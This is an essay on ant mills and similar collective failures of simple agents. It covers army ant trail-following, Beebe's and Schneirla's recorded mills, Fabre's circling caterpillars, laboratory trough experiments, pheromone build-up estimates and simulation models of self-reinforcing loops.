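# Ant mills and other collective failures of simple agents

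## Simple agents, local rules and what counts as a collective failure

An ant mill, or death spiral, is a group of army ants that keeps walking in a closed loop, each ant following the scent and the bodies just ahead of her, often until many of them die. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with any of the ants. Each behaves roughly as she does on an ordinary hunt, when the same behaviour feeds a colony of several hundred thousand. Fish, locusts, human crowds and groups of computer programs can fail in related ways. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have each studied part of the problem, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from the study of social insects.

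### Simple agents and local rules

A simple agent is a unit that acts by a few fixed rules on what it senses nearby and has no picture of the whole group. A local rule uses only information available at the agent's own position. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues use such rules in a review to explain how insect societies organise themselves. In their account of self-organisation, a pattern appears at the level of the group although its members interact using only local information.

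Army ants use a local rule to maintain bridges made of their own bodies. When a trail crosses a gap between two leaves, some of the ants hook their legs together and the rest run over them. Garnier, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *Stability and Responsiveness in a Self-Organized Living Architecture*, filmed these bridges, removed every ant and watched the bridges form again. They also tracked fifty individual ants and found that an ant stayed in place longer when more ants ran over her and when she was attached to more neighbours. The total traffic over the gap had no detectable effect on how long ants stayed. An ant in the bridge therefore doesn't need to know how wide the gap is or how many nestmates are waiting to cross. The rule still works well. Traffic was back to its earlier level 30 seconds after the researchers removed the bridge, when the new one contained only 43% as many ants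 as before.

Calling ants simple agents means only that, for the task in question, a short rule applied to local information accounts for most of what they do. Feinerman and Korman, in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, stress that a single ant has a large repertoire of behaviour and can find her way over long distances. Scouts of some species inspect a possible nest site for its volume, entrance size and light level, and seem to combine these into a single grade. Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, report that an army ant forced to make a U-turn on a raid trail soon turns back to her former heading without needing to bump into another ant, which suggests that she has some sense of direction to go on as well as scent and touch.

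### Marks and feedback

Stigmergy is coordination through marks left in the environment instead of direct messages. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a nest. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe his puzzle in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. Each insect seems to go about her own business and pay little attention to her nestmates, yet the colony's work as a whole looks coordinated. Grassé proposed that termites coordinate through the nest itself. A termite comes across some configuration of building material and adds to it, which changes what the next termite comes across.

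Ants do much the same with trail pheromones, scents that they lay on the ground and other ants follow. The ant that laid a scent may be far away by the time another ant meets it.

Trails are also the standard example of positive feedback, in which more of something causes still more of it. An ant that has found food marks the ground with scent on her way home. The scent brings out nestmates, who find the food and add their own scent, which brings out more nestmates.

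Negative feedback is a process in which more of something causes less of it. Trail scent evaporates constantly, and the more there is on the ground, the more disappears each minute. A trail's strength therefore depends on how densely ants are using it, as *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* explains, and a trail that no ants renew fades. Crowding has a similar effect. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, found that congestion at feeding sites kept colonies of the black garden ant from concentrating on one feeder and ignoring an equally good one.

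The balance between the two kinds of feedback depends partly on the number of ants and on what they do when they reach the food. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, a colony needs more ants to maintain a trail if its scent evaporates quickly. Feinerman and Korman note that in many species, ants strengthen a trail only on the way back, and only if they themselves found the food worth having, so a confused first ant attracts some followers, but they do little to reinforce its trail. Without such a check, positive feedback amplifies mistakes as readily as discoveries, and early reinforcement can keep a colony on the worse of two trails.

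### An army ant colony at work

More than 200 species are called army ants. The best studied is *Eciton burchellii*, which lives in lowland forest from southern Mexico to Brazil and Peru. Its workers are nearly blind and find their way mostly by scent and touch. A colony has a single queen and 150,000 to 700,000 workers, according to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16*, the army ant chapter of Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson's textbook. Garnier and colleagues give 700,000 as the average for the genus.

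The colony forms a bivouac, a solid hanging mass of its workers up to a metre across, instead of building a nest. The workers hook onto one another with the claws on their feet, in chains and nets that pile up in layers. The queen and brood sit inside, sheltered by little except the workers' bodies. The colony stays in one place for two or three weeks, then spends about as long moving to a new site at the end of each day.

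A raid begins at dawn, when the chains break up and the ants tumble to the ground in a churning heap that spreads outward on all sides. The raid has no direction at first. T. C. Schneirla, the American psychologist who spent most of his career studying these ants, saw that the ants in some sector happen to advance faster than the rest, and that ants from the other sectors soon move into that one. After that, pressure from the ants arriving behind keeps the swarm on course, usually within about 15 degrees either way.

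No ant leads the swarm. The large soldiers that run along the edges of the column have little control over the other workers and serve almost entirely as a defence force, though the Victorian naturalist Thomas Belt took them for "officers" directing the march. The advance depends on the ants that happen to be in front. According to AntWiki, a worker at the edge of the swarm presses forward a few centimetres onto unmarked ground, laying a small quantity of scent from the tip of her abdomen, then runs back into the crowd. Another worker takes her place at once and, because the marked ground now reaches a few centimetres further, turns back a little further out.

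Thousands of short, hesitant forays move the front forward by as much as 20 metres an hour. A worker on an open trail runs at about 13 centimetres a second, more than twenty times as fast. The front is slower because no ant runs far ahead of the group. This keeps the front in one piece, with hardly any ants lost, and maintains a continuous scent trail back to the bivouac. When a worker meets prey, she lays extra scent, which draws nestmates towards that spot.

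At full strength, the swarm Schneirla described is at least 15 metres wide and one to two metres deep, and contains tens of thousands of ants. Behind it the ants form columns, in which workers carrying prey home run against the stream of workers coming out. Couzin and Franks filmed an 11-centimetre stretch of trail in Panama and tracked 113 meetings between an outbound ant and a returning one. Outbound ants swerved more sharply than returning ants, many of which were carrying prey. Couzin and Franks then built a computer model in which every ant turns towards the stronger scent, turns away from ants in her path and has a preferred direction along the trail. When they added the difference in swerving, the simulated ants formed three lanes, with returning ants in the middle, where the scent is strongest, and outbound ants on both sides. The filmed ants ran in the same three lanes. The lanes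 make head-on collisions rarer, and traffic in the model flowed best when the simulated ants swerved about as much as real ones do.

A colony may have 200,000 foragers out at once on trails more than 100 metres long, and they can bring home over 30,000 items of prey in one day's raid.

In an army ant raid that advances as a column, only a minority of the foragers meet new ground, as *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* points out. The majority run over the path of their predecessors and add almost nothing to the search. Following is useful because the trail leads from a bivouac to fresh hunting ground, but the rule of following a trail includes no check that it still leads there.

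### What counts as a failure

A collective failure is an outcome that is bad for a group or its purpose even though every member follows its normal rule without malfunctioning. The outcome must be bad by a stated measure, such as the survival of the members, the reproduction of the colony or the goal of whoever designed the group. The same members must also be able to do better in a different arrangement.

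It is important to state the measure of failure because the same outcome can be a failure by one measure and a success by another. When a colony of the related species *Eciton hamatum* is ready to divide, it rears about six young queens. Usually one leaves with some of the workers. Small clusters of workers hold the others back and eventually abandon them to die. This is a failure if measured by the young queens' survival, even though the colony reproduces this way, by splitting in two.

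Requiring that no member malfunctions excludes groups that fail because some members are sick or damaged. Animals that are working normally can still behave in ways that look absurd. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment by Smith on *Paralastor*, a solitary wasp that builds a curved mud funnel over the entrance to her burrow. She builds it in five stages, and the look of each finished stage is her cue to begin the next. Smith made a round hole in the neck of a half-built funnel. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first, because a round hole in mud normally prompts her to start building. She followed her rule correctly in response to a misleading cue. This is not a collective failure, because it involved only one wasp.

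The comparison with a different arrangement is the hardest part to apply. "Arrangement" has to include the rules the members follow, who is near whom, and what passes between them. False alarms show the difficulty. An ant that senses danger releases a volatile scent, nearby ants do the same, and the alarm spreads in moments. Feinerman and Korman treat the occasional false alarm as a trade-off for speed. A false alarm wastes effort even though no ant has malfunctioned, but under a more cautious rule the same ants might lose more in real attacks than they saved by avoiding false alarms. False alarms alone therefore don't count as a collective failure, but they would begin to if someone could describe an arrangement that avoided most of them and responded just as quickly to real danger.

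Natural selection has not removed collective failures from insect colonies. Bonabeau and colleagues note that self-organised systems are not necessarily adaptive, and that the ones in social insects serve their colonies because selection has adjusted details such as how quickly a scent evaporates or how strong it must be before an ant responds. Selection can only make such adjustments for conditions that colonies meet often enough to matter, so the same rule may fail on a bare floor or after a cloudburst.

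Collective failure also differs from the harm people do one another when their interests conflict. The textbook example of such harm is the overgrazed common. Each herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small share of the damage to the pasture, so each has a reason to add more, and the pasture is ruined even though the herders may foresee it. Quotas, fees or private ownership might solve this problem by changing the herders' incentives, but they would not help a group whose members want the same thing and have nothing to gain at one another's expense.

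Army ant workers come close to that condition. They are nearly always sterile, so they can pass on their genes only through the colony's brood. Feinerman and Korman describe genetic conflict inside such colonies as minimal. Couzin and Franks contrast the ants with people on a busy pavement, who form similar lanes but generally try to shorten their own journey, sometimes making everyone else's longer. Some conflict does occur among the ants. While a colony is preparing to divide, its workers take sides between the old queen and the new brood, and there is evidence that workers on the old queen's side eat brood from the other. On a raid, however, it is hard to see what any worker could gain from another's death.

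This makes army ants an unusually clear case. When heavy rain cuts a party of workers off from the colony and they circle until they die, the outcome is bad for both the workers and the colony, which loses them. Each ant follows the scent and stays with the crowd, as she would on any raid. If their column still reached the bivouac, the same ants would be carrying prey home.

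## What observers have seen army ants do in a mill

Most retellings of the ant mill go back to *Edge of the Jungle* (1921) by the American naturalist William Beebe, who directed a tropical research station at Kartabo in British Guiana, now Guyana. Beebe describes a column of *Eciton burchellii* that walked round a loop 1,200 feet (about 365 metres) long until the second day. Later writers have changed some of what he reported and usually leave out what people had done to the colony the day before.

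### Beebe's loop at Kartabo

The colony had hung its bivouac near the door of the station's outhouse. Beebe thought it was the same colony that had nested in that spot eighteen months earlier. As before, he and his companions broke up the bivouac, and this time they killed about three quarters of the ants with what he calls "various deadly chemicals". The survivors still raided a small wasp nest late that afternoon and carried off the larvae. That night, Beebe saw them by lantern light, wandering around the compound with no common direction.

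At six the next morning, Beebe found a broad, fast column of ants crossing the compound towards the beach. He traced it back under the servants' quarters and through two clumps of bamboo to the outhouse. Later he followed it the other way, down to the river sand, through undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank and through light jungle, and arrived at the outhouse again. He checked several times before he believed that the column formed a closed loop. Its two ends met on a fallen log a few feet from where the bivouac had been.

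The column was six ants wide in many places. Most of the ants carried eggs or larvae, and many carried food, including larvae from the wasp nest. Beebe concluded that they were moving to a new home, and what they carried supports this. According to AntWiki, when a colony of this species moves, the workers stop taking food into the old bivouac at about dusk and carry it, along with their own larvae, down a scented trail to the new site. They usually finish by midnight, but Beebe's ants were still carrying brood at six in the morning and went on all day. His mill was therefore probably a colony move that went wrong, rather than the lost raiding party of the usual story.

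Several kinds of beetle and fly that live among army ants circled with them. One fat beetle ran out of breath every few feet, stopped while the ants climbed over it, and then set off again at the speed of the column.

Heavy rain at noon thinned the column almost to nothing for an hour. When the sun came out, the lines joined up and the circling resumed, and it was still going at midnight. By the second morning many ants had weakened and dropped their loads, and the column had slowed. It dwindled to a thin single line. Then one exhausted ant strayed off the loop along the beach and threw the ants behind her into confusion. Several followed her scent instead of the trail back to the outhouse. The rest gradually went after them, down the beach and into the jungle, and Beebe never learned whether they survived.

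### Errors in the retellings

The best-known number in the story is that each ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap, but this doesn't agree with Beebe's own measurements. He timed the loaded ants at 2 to 2.75 inches a second, so a lap of 1,200 feet (14,400 inches) would take two hours at the slower speed and just under an hour and a half at the faster. Beebe seems to have calculated the lap time from the speed and made a mistake, since he introduces it with "so" and doesn't mention following any ant all the way round.

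He also guessed that an ant had gone round "perhaps fifteen times". Fifteen laps at his measured speeds would take between 22 and 30 hours, about as long as the ants had been walking by the second morning. At two and a half hours per lap, they would have taken more than 37 hours.

The lap-time error has spread into scientific writing. *Collective vortex behaviors* (Delcourt, Bode and Denoël, 2016), a review of circling in organisms from bacteria to humans, repeats it and also gives 365 metres as the diameter of the loop, when that was the circumference. A loop 365 metres across would be more than a kilometre around.

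Other changes make the story grimmer. TYWKIWDBI's *Now popularly referred to as a "death spiral"* (2010), a blog post, quotes a version in which "ever increasing numbers of dead bodies" litter the route. Beebe saw larvae and food that tired ants had dropped, which he compared to weapons thrown away by a retreating army. He calls the last ants half dead but doesn't describe any corpses. Some ants probably died, because the column shrank so much, but he gives no count of the ants at the start or the end.

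A mill can break up without any help, as Beebe's did. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) uses Beebe's mill as its example, yet says that the cycle can't be broken once it forms and that the ants march until they die of exhaustion. HuffPost's *Ant Mill Makes Swarming Creatures Commit Mass Suicide* calls the deaths suicide in its headline, but nothing that Beebe or anyone else has reported suggests that the ants are trying to die.

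The chemicals matter most because a collective failure requires members that are working normally, and some of these ants may have been poisoned. Residue may also have spoiled the scent trails around the outhouse, where the loop began and ended. But the survivors were well enough to raid a wasp nest within hours, and the next day they kept up a steady pace while carrying loads. The attack seems more likely to have done its damage by scattering the colony. The ants had lost their bivouac and most of their nestmates, and Beebe doesn't mention a queen. Even so, his loop is weak evidence about how healthy colonies behave when people leave them alone.

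### Who described circling first

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler described a mill before either Beebe or the psychologist Schneirla, though popular accounts credit one of those two with the first description. Wheeler saw it in the laboratory, in the species *Eciton schmitti*, and Schneirla (1944) discusses the case in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*. Delcourt and colleagues date Wheeler's account to 1910, eleven years before Beebe's book. Of the three accounts, Beebe's is the earliest from the wild.

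The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre had described the same kind of circling in caterpillars even earlier. His account, published in French in 1899, is the most detailed of the early ones. Pine processionary caterpillars travel in single file, each with its head touching the one in front. Each caterpillar lays a silk thread as it walks, and the threads form a ribbon that the group follows back to its nest after a night's feeding. Fabre (1916), in *The Life of the Caterpillar*, explains that the leader differs from the others only in its position. With no thread to follow, it swings its head from side to side and tests the ground. When Fabre removed the leader, the second caterpillar took over and did the same.

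Fabre wanted to know what caterpillars would do on a track with no end. He first tried to bend their silk ribbon into a loop by hand, but it broke, or the leader refused it. Then on 30 January 1896 a long file of them climbed one of the big plant pots in his greenhouse and began to walk round the rim, which measured 1.35 metres. Within a quarter of an hour the leader had come up behind the last caterpillar. Fabre swept away those still climbing and brushed off every thread between the rim and the ground. The ring no longer had a leader, so none of the caterpillars was searching for a route.

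He expected them to give up after an hour or two, but they stayed for a week. They stopped during the cold nights and started again when the air warmed, though fresh pine branches were less than a hand's breadth away.

Breaking the ring was not enough to free the caterpillars. After one hard frost, Fabre found them huddled in two heaps. Each heap formed a file with its own leader, and he thought they would escape, but the files met and closed the ring again. After another frost, seven caterpillars went over the inner edge of the pot and climbed the palm growing in it. They found nothing to eat and followed their own thread back to the rim. Meanwhile, the others had resumed circling, with a gap in the ring. The caterpillar leading the line could have turned in any direction but kept to the old silk. On 4 February, a warm day, five went halfway down the outside of the pot and climbed back up,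 leaving threads that the others began to follow down two days later. By sunset they were all back in the nest.

Fabre estimated the total at 335 laps and 453 metres by assuming that the caterpillars had walked for half of the seven days and multiplying those 84 hours by their average speed of nine centimetres a minute. He thought the episode proved the stupidity of insects. He reported no deaths among the caterpillars, which left only after cold and tiredness had scattered some of them off the ribbon and those strays had laid new threads leading away from it. Beebe's ants got out in much the same way when a tired ant made a new trail.

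### Schneirla's mill in Panama

Schneirla's ants were circling in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They belonged to a species he called *Eciton praedator*, now classified as *Labidus praedator*. Like *Eciton burchellii*, it hunts in broad swarms. He considered how the mill had probably started and why it lasted, and compared it with Fabre's caterpillars, Wheeler's laboratory ants and the milling of fish in schools.

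Delcourt and colleagues describe his mill as much smaller than Beebe's, a disc that turned on the spot. Many people now picture a death spiral like this, as a dense wheel of ants on open ground. Beebe's loop was a thin line that ran under a building and through a log, and he discovered its shape only by walking all of it.

Later accounts differ on how long Schneirla's ants survived. According to The Daily Ant's *The Spiral of Death* (2024), most died by the end of the following day. Delcourt and colleagues write that the mill lasted seven days and ended only because the ants starved or dried out. Both could be true if a few ants kept circling for days after the rest had died. But a mistake in their review is perhaps more likely, since it gives the same seven days for Fabre's caterpillars in the sentence before and also gets the size of Beebe's loop wrong. Both accounts say the mill killed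 many ants, so Schneirla's case supports the name "death spiral" much better than Beebe's does.

### How common, how large and how deadly mills are

No one knows how often mills form. Schneirla called his case unique, and by 1944 he had been publishing research on army ants for more than ten years. Delcourt and colleagues' catalogue of circling animals lists only five publications on army ants, from 1910 to 2003, two of them Schneirla's. People have since filmed other mills, so the behaviour can't be quite as rare as his title suggests. Observers would also usually miss a short-lived loop under leaf litter.

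Mills vary greatly in size. The mill in HuffPost's video contained a few dozen *Labidus praedator*. The magazine Discover Wildlife describes mills that start when many hundreds of ants become separated from the main trail. Beebe's mill must have been far larger, although he didn't estimate the number of ants. If the colony was of normal size for the species, the quarter that survived the chemicals would have numbered about 40,000 to 175,000 workers.

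The death rate is just as uncertain. Most of Schneirla's ants died, while Beebe's column broke up after more than a day and left in poor condition. Two cases are too few to give a rate, and the reports are probably biased towards the worst outcomes, because an observer is more likely to write about a mill that runs for a day and leaves a ring of dead ants than about one that breaks up in ten minutes. Writers who simply say that the ants circle until they die are treating the worst recorded outcome as the normal one.

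### Why selection has not removed the behaviour

Ants that die in a mill are a loss to their colony. Delcourt and colleagues list "no evident function" for circling in army ants, though they suggest a benefit, such as better feeding, for many of the other animals in their catalogue. The usual explanation is that milling is a by-product of the way army ants hunt. Workers follow one another closely, which lets the colony hunt in a mass but occasionally leads them into a loop.

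The biologist Frédéric Delsuc added a historical argument in 2003, in a commentary titled *Army ants trapped by their evolutionary history*. He was responding to a new family tree of the army ants, based on three nuclear genes, one mitochondrial gene and the ants' anatomy. The tree indicated that all army ants descend from a single ancestor that lived in the middle of the Cretaceous period, roughly 100 million years ago. Biologists had previously believed that army ants in the Americas and the Old World evolved their way of life separately. If the tree is right, all army ants inherited it from that ancestor as a set of traits called the army ant syndrome, which includes always foraging in groups and regularly moving the colony. No known species of army ant lacked any of these traits. Delsuc counted the "curious and fatal" mill as part of this inheritance. As his title implies, army ants have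 never evolved out of a way of life that exposes them to mills.

The family tree supports only part of this argument. It can show when the army ant syndrome arose and whether any species later lost it, but not why the others kept it. Army ants might be stuck with the syndrome because losing one part would ruin the rest. They might equally have kept it for 100 million years because it went on feeding them well, in which case "trapped" is the wrong word. The tree also contains no information about mills, such as which species form them or how many workers die in them.

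Later work has also undermined the idea that the army ant syndrome evolved only once. *The rise of army ants and their relatives* (2014) described the relationships among the main branches of the wider group as almost completely unresolved. Marek Borowiec's *Generic revision of the ant subfamily Dorylinae* (2016) suggests one reason. The living members of this subfamily, which includes the army ants, share an ancestor that lived 70 to 100 million years ago, and its descendants split into many lineages soon afterwards. When lineages split in quick succession, few genetic differences build up between splits, so their order is hard to recover. *Independent evolution of a living bridge* (2026) cites Borowiec for the view that the syndrome evolved twice, once in the New World and once in the Old.

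If mass foraging evolved separately in two lineages, a single ancient commitment is less likely to explain the mill, but the mill could still be a by-product of mass foraging. Mass foraging probably brings large benefits if it evolved twice, and each lineage may have acquired the risk of mills along with it. Researchers could test this by looking for mills in Old World army ants. The cases from Wheeler, Beebe and Schneirla all involve New World species, so they can't settle the question.

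Fabre's caterpillars are another reason to doubt that the history of army ants is the main cause. They are not ants, and they circled for a week on a trail of silk. Delcourt and colleagues also list circular trails in the larvae of a fungus gnat. Like army ants, these animals follow one another, and this habit can apparently produce a loop in any lineage that has it.

The harm to a colony may also be too small for selection to act on strongly. A mill that killed 500 workers would take about a tenth of one percent of a colony of 500,000, while close following helps the colony every day it hunts. A loop like Beebe's, with most of the surviving workers and much of the brood in it, could destroy a colony, but that one formed only after people had killed most of the ants. The by-product explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how many workers colonies lose to mills in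 a normal year, or whether ants that followed a little less closely would bring home less food.

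## How a trail closes into a loop, holds and breaks

A mill forms when a group of army ants loses the colony's trail and follows scent that its own members have laid. Each lap adds scent, which probably makes the loop harder to leave. Researchers know much less about how the loop first closes than about what happens afterwards, because they can start a mill by putting ants in a circular trough.

### How the loop closes

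A mill usually starts when something disturbs the scent between a party of foragers and the main column of a raid, leaving the party on its own, according to a scientist quoted in the magazine New Statesman. Heavy rain is the most likely cause, and Schneirla thought it had started the mill he observed in Panama. Ants bunch together during a downpour, and when the rain stops, those at the edge of the group move first. They stay in contact with the ants beside them, so they mostly run along the edge instead of away from it, laying scent as they go. Because the edge is a closed curve, the first ants to get all the way round meet their own scent, and others follow them.

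Beebe's loop can't have begun like this, since no huddle of ants is 365 metres around. More likely, the head of a moving column ran into the column's own track. Beebe found the loop already complete, but we can infer the next step from how army ants explore. Ants at the front keep turning back only while the ground ahead is unmarked. On a marked trail, an ant follows the scent and reinforces it, as Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet describe in their model of a raiding column. Once the front ants step onto an existing track, they run along it. The column then has no front, and all its ants are following, like Fabre's caterpillars on the plant pot.

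Ants come to little harm from following their own column's scent when the trail has a destination. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which such a trail improves with use. Agents follow the current trail from a source to a target, and on the way back they lay scent and make corrections that shift the paths of later agents. This works only if the trail has two ends. An ant in a mill never arrives anywhere, so she never makes a return trip, and she lays her scent on the path she was already following.

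Termites also circle, and *Emergent dynamical phases and collective motion in termites* (2025) uses them to question whether scent can start a mill. Scout termites lay trails to food only if it is worth collecting, and a circular path in a laboratory leads to no food. Even if scent kept the termites circling for a while, it wouldn't explain how they began. The paper suggests that they start for the same reasons as simulated particles that circle without scent.

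The point about food matters less for army ants, which mark the ground as they move whether or not they have found prey. The point about beginnings does apply, because ants can't follow scent in a circle until some ants have walked in one. In Schneirla's explanation, touch produces that first circle. The bodies in the huddle set the curve, and scent guides the ants once the first of them have completed it. In Beebe's case the column only had to wander back across its own path once, which seems quite possible for a scattered colony moving at night.

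### Mills in a trough

In experiments published in 1991, Nigel Franks and his colleagues deliberately created mills by putting 40 *Eciton burchellii* workers into a circular trough 0.75 metres in circumference. In three of four mills, the ants sped up by roughly a fifth as they kept circling. The researchers also found that ants' running speed on an old trail fell with a half-life of about 132 minutes.

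Researchers testing a model of swarm raids needed to know how an ant's speed depends on the strength of the trail under her. A mill is convenient for this because the same ants keep adding scent to the same short stretch of ground. The relationship was S-shaped. Speed changes little while the scent is faint, rises steeply over a middle range and then levels off.

The ants often ran round the trough in both directions. This doesn't fit the popular account, repeated in *Exploring the Ant Mill* (Das, 2017), that each ant follows the one in front until they all die. In two-way traffic, many of the ants a worker meets are coming straight at her. They are all following the scent on the same ground, which can keep them circling in either direction.

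Other laboratory mills do settle on one direction. According to the scientist in the New Statesman, Couzin and Franks showed in 2003 that after a period of disorder the ants collectively pick a direction at random through direct interactions. The two results may be compatible, because scent could determine where the ants run while collisions determine which way round they go. A mill could then start two-way and become one-way later, or stay two-way if the ants are too sparse to collide often.

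In the trough experiments, walls kept the ants on the circle, so Franks and his colleagues measured how scent affects an ant's speed, but not whether it stops her from leaving. The experiments also included only four mills, and in one of them the ants didn't speed up.

### How much scent builds up

The trough measurements allow a rough estimate of how strong the scent in a mill becomes. The estimate uses speed as a measure of scent, so scent also halves in about 132 minutes, losing 0.522% each minute. It also assumes that every ant leaves the same amount of scent each time she passes a given point.

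An ant running at 0.063 metres a second completes a 0.75-metre lap in just under 12 seconds. Forty ants therefore pass each point about 202 times a minute. The scent builds up until evaporation removes as much each minute as the ants add, which happens when

0.00522 × S = 202,

where S is the amount of scent at that point, counted in single-ant deposits. The answer is about 38,600. Reaching it takes many hours. After the first hour the trail would hold about 10,400 deposits, and after a little over two hours about half the final amount.

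For any loop, the balance is

S = Nv / (Lk),

where N is the number of ants, v their speed, L the length of the loop and k the rate of decay. N divided by L is the number of ants per metre, so a long loop can be as strongly scented as a short one if the ants are equally close together. The trough held about 53 ants per metre. At that spacing, Beebe's loop would have needed about 19,500 ants, which is fewer than the 40,000 or more that may have survived his chemicals. His ants also ran at nearly the same speed as those in the trough, between 5 and 7 centimetres a second.

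A lap of Beebe's loop took between 87 and 120 minutes. By the same estimate, the scent would still have 53% to 63% of its strength after one lap, even if no other ant had passed. Evaporation was therefore much too slow to break the loop between laps. On a trail that leads to a bivouac, scent that outlasts the traffic by an hour or two does little harm and may help ants that return late.

The figure of 38,600 could be far off. The relationship between scent and speed is S-shaped, so speed doesn't halve whenever scent does. On a very strong trail, an ant may hardly slow down while much of the scent disappears, but in the steep middle range, a small loss of scent may slow her a lot. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Scent may also not last as long on wet leaf litter as in a trough. But the balance is so high that the main result holds despite large errors. If scent disappeared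 ten times as fast, the 40 ants would still maintain nearly 3,900 deposits at each point.

Speed adds a second, weaker feedback. Ants run faster on stronger scent, so they pass each point more often and leave more scent there. The level at which the scent balances out is proportional to speed, so running a fifth faster raises it by only a fifth, and the process can't go much further because the S-shaped curve levels off. Most of the build-up comes from ants repeatedly passing the same place.

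It is reasonable to infer that ants leave a strongly scented loop less often than a weak one, since an ant that drifts to one side has a strong trail beside her and bare ground on the other side. Simulations usually include a similar rule, but nothing above proves it.

### Simulated mills

Das, then a student at Phillips Exeter Academy, tried to show mathematically that a mill is a balance between two tendencies in ants, moving towards stronger scent and keeping their heading. If they only moved towards stronger scent, they would pile up in the middle of the mill, and if they only kept their heading, they would run off in straight lines.

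Das's first attempt failed. It described the density of ants at every position and heading with a linear equation, and the only steady solution was one with no ants. The second attempt treated the ants as a kind of fluid. They drift towards scent, they produce scent in proportion to their density, and the slope of the scent also changes their velocity. For steady circling at speed v and distance r from the centre, this requires

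v² / r = −b (dg/dr),

where g is the strength of the scent and b is how strongly ants respond to its slope. The left side is the inward acceleration that anything needs to stay on a circle. The right side is the inward push that the ants get from scent that is stronger towards the middle. Das found a steady solution of this kind, and numerical tests indicated that small disturbances to it die away.

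The solution makes sense only within a ring-shaped region, because it gives an infinite density of ants close to the centre and a negative density far enough out. Das therefore set an inner and an outer edge before testing whether the solution was stable. The model supports the idea that attraction and inertia can balance, but it doesn't explain how real ants would end up in such a ring.

*A General Statistical Mechanics Framework for the Collective Motion of Animals* (2021) explains even less about how a mill starts. In its simulated "death mill", a leader begins in the middle and lays a chemical trail along a spiral. The spiral is a setting of the simulation, and the paper says it was chosen only to reproduce what people have seen in nature and in laboratories.

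A mill is more informative when it turns up in a simulation of something else. *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (Malíčková, Yates and Boďová, 2015) models ordinary foraging. Its ants walk at a constant speed and affect one another only through two scents. An ant searching for food lays scent A and follows scent B. Once she reaches food, she lays B and follows A back to the nest. Scent A therefore marks the way to the nest and B the way to the food.

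Every half second, a simulated ant takes a step two body lengths long. If the scent at one antenna is stronger than at the other by more than a tiny proportion, it turns 30 degrees towards that side. It also turns by a random amount, which shrinks where the scent is strong but never reaches zero. This is one way to model the idea that strong scent makes ants less likely to stray. The body size, speed and randomness are based on the pharaoh ant, a species about two millimetres long that is not an army ant.

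In the basic set-up, the food was 15 centimetres from the nest, and after about eight minutes most of the ants were on a narrow trail between the two. Small mills then formed on this working trail. When scent A spread more slowly than scent B, the mills tended to form beside the food. The general rise in B towards the food is shallow there, so a searching ant may instead follow fresh spots of B laid nearby by ants that have just left the food. Meanwhile, some of the returning ants follow the A that searching ants are laying. The two groups are then following each other's scent, and if they happen to be in the right positions, they go round in a loop.

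In one run, a cluster of searching ants was circling near the food with a few returning ones at 750 seconds. The cluster had grown by 770 seconds and had broken up by about 778, through random turns or the decay of the local scent. Its ants then found the food almost simultaneously and headed home together. The loop delayed the colony somewhat, a much smaller loss than Schneirla's ants suffered.

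These mills are short-lived partly because of the model's scent rules. An ant lays scent for only 80 seconds after leaving the nest or the food, and she gets a new supply only by reaching one of them. Scent A disappears after 200 seconds and scent B after 100, so a mill that no new ants join must run out of scent within a few minutes. Malíčková and colleagues think that ants with a single scent could do worse, because they would follow the same scent they lay and might circle until it was all gone. Beebe's column of army ants circled for more than a day, so army ants may have much larger supplies or use them more slowly. The model therefore explains how two useful rules can produce a loop better than it explains how a loop can last long enough to kill.

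Mokhtari, Patterson and Höfling (2021), in *Spontaneous trail formation in populations of auto-chemotactic walkers*, simulated agents with an unlimited supply of scent and no nest or food to find. The agents walk at a constant speed, drift randomly off course and push one another apart on contact. At regular intervals each one drops a mark that records the agent's direction, and any agent that comes close to the mark turns to line up with that direction. The marks don't attract agents from a distance, and they disappear after a fixed time. If the agents are the size and speed of black garden ants, the marks last about 100 seconds and the simulated square is about a metre across. The square's opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off one side comes back on the other.

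When the agents aligned weakly with the marks and were sparse, they stayed scattered. With stronger alignment and more agents, they gathered on long trails. The researchers described this growth with a simple equation for n, the share of agents on a trail:

dn/dt = −γn + α(1 − n)A.

Here γ is the rate at which agents lose the trail, α is the rate at which agents elsewhere join it when they hit it, and A is the share of the ground that trails cover. Trails cover more ground when more agents use them, so A = cn, where c is a constant. A trail can then last only if cα > γ, meaning that a thin trail gains agents faster than it loses them. The share of agents on trails rose from 3% to 27% to 67% as the strength of alignment relative to random drift increased from 0.5 to 1 to 5.

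Following more closely made trails better up to that point, but then the trails began to twist. Agents that align very strongly can follow kinks and tight curves, and eventually circles. In a dense crowd with an alignment strength of 10, more than 2,000 agents formed a rotating cluster next to a long trail. They coexisted for a long time before the cluster absorbed the trail. The agents followed the same rule throughout, and only its strength and the number of agents had changed.

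Unlike an ant trail, the trail that disappeared had no nest or food at either end. Because the edges of the square join, even the straight trails led back to where they started. In the simulation, a compact mill can outcompete a long trail for agents, but ants also enter a real colony's trail from the bivouac, and these might keep it going.

The marks also differ from what Franks found in his trough because they carry a direction, which pushes agents to go round the same way. Mokhtari and colleagues ran a few simulations with marks that indicate only the line of travel, which an agent can follow either way. Trails still formed, and the overall behaviour was similar. Running that version at high density and strong alignment would help test whether it produces two-way mills.

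A strong response to scent may be enough to trap even a single walker. *Self-Trapping of Microorganisms Steering Toward their Own Trail* (2025) estimates how strongly a microbe would have to turn towards a chemical it has just released before its own trail might trap it. Physicists understand such lone walkers much better than groups whose members all respond to one another's trails. *Collective dynamics of trail-interacting particles* (2025) calls the collective behaviour "poorly understood".

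### What ends a mill

Some mills end because the ants die or become too exhausted to walk. Before then, a straying ant, rain, evaporation of the trail, or contact with the rest of the colony might break up a mill.

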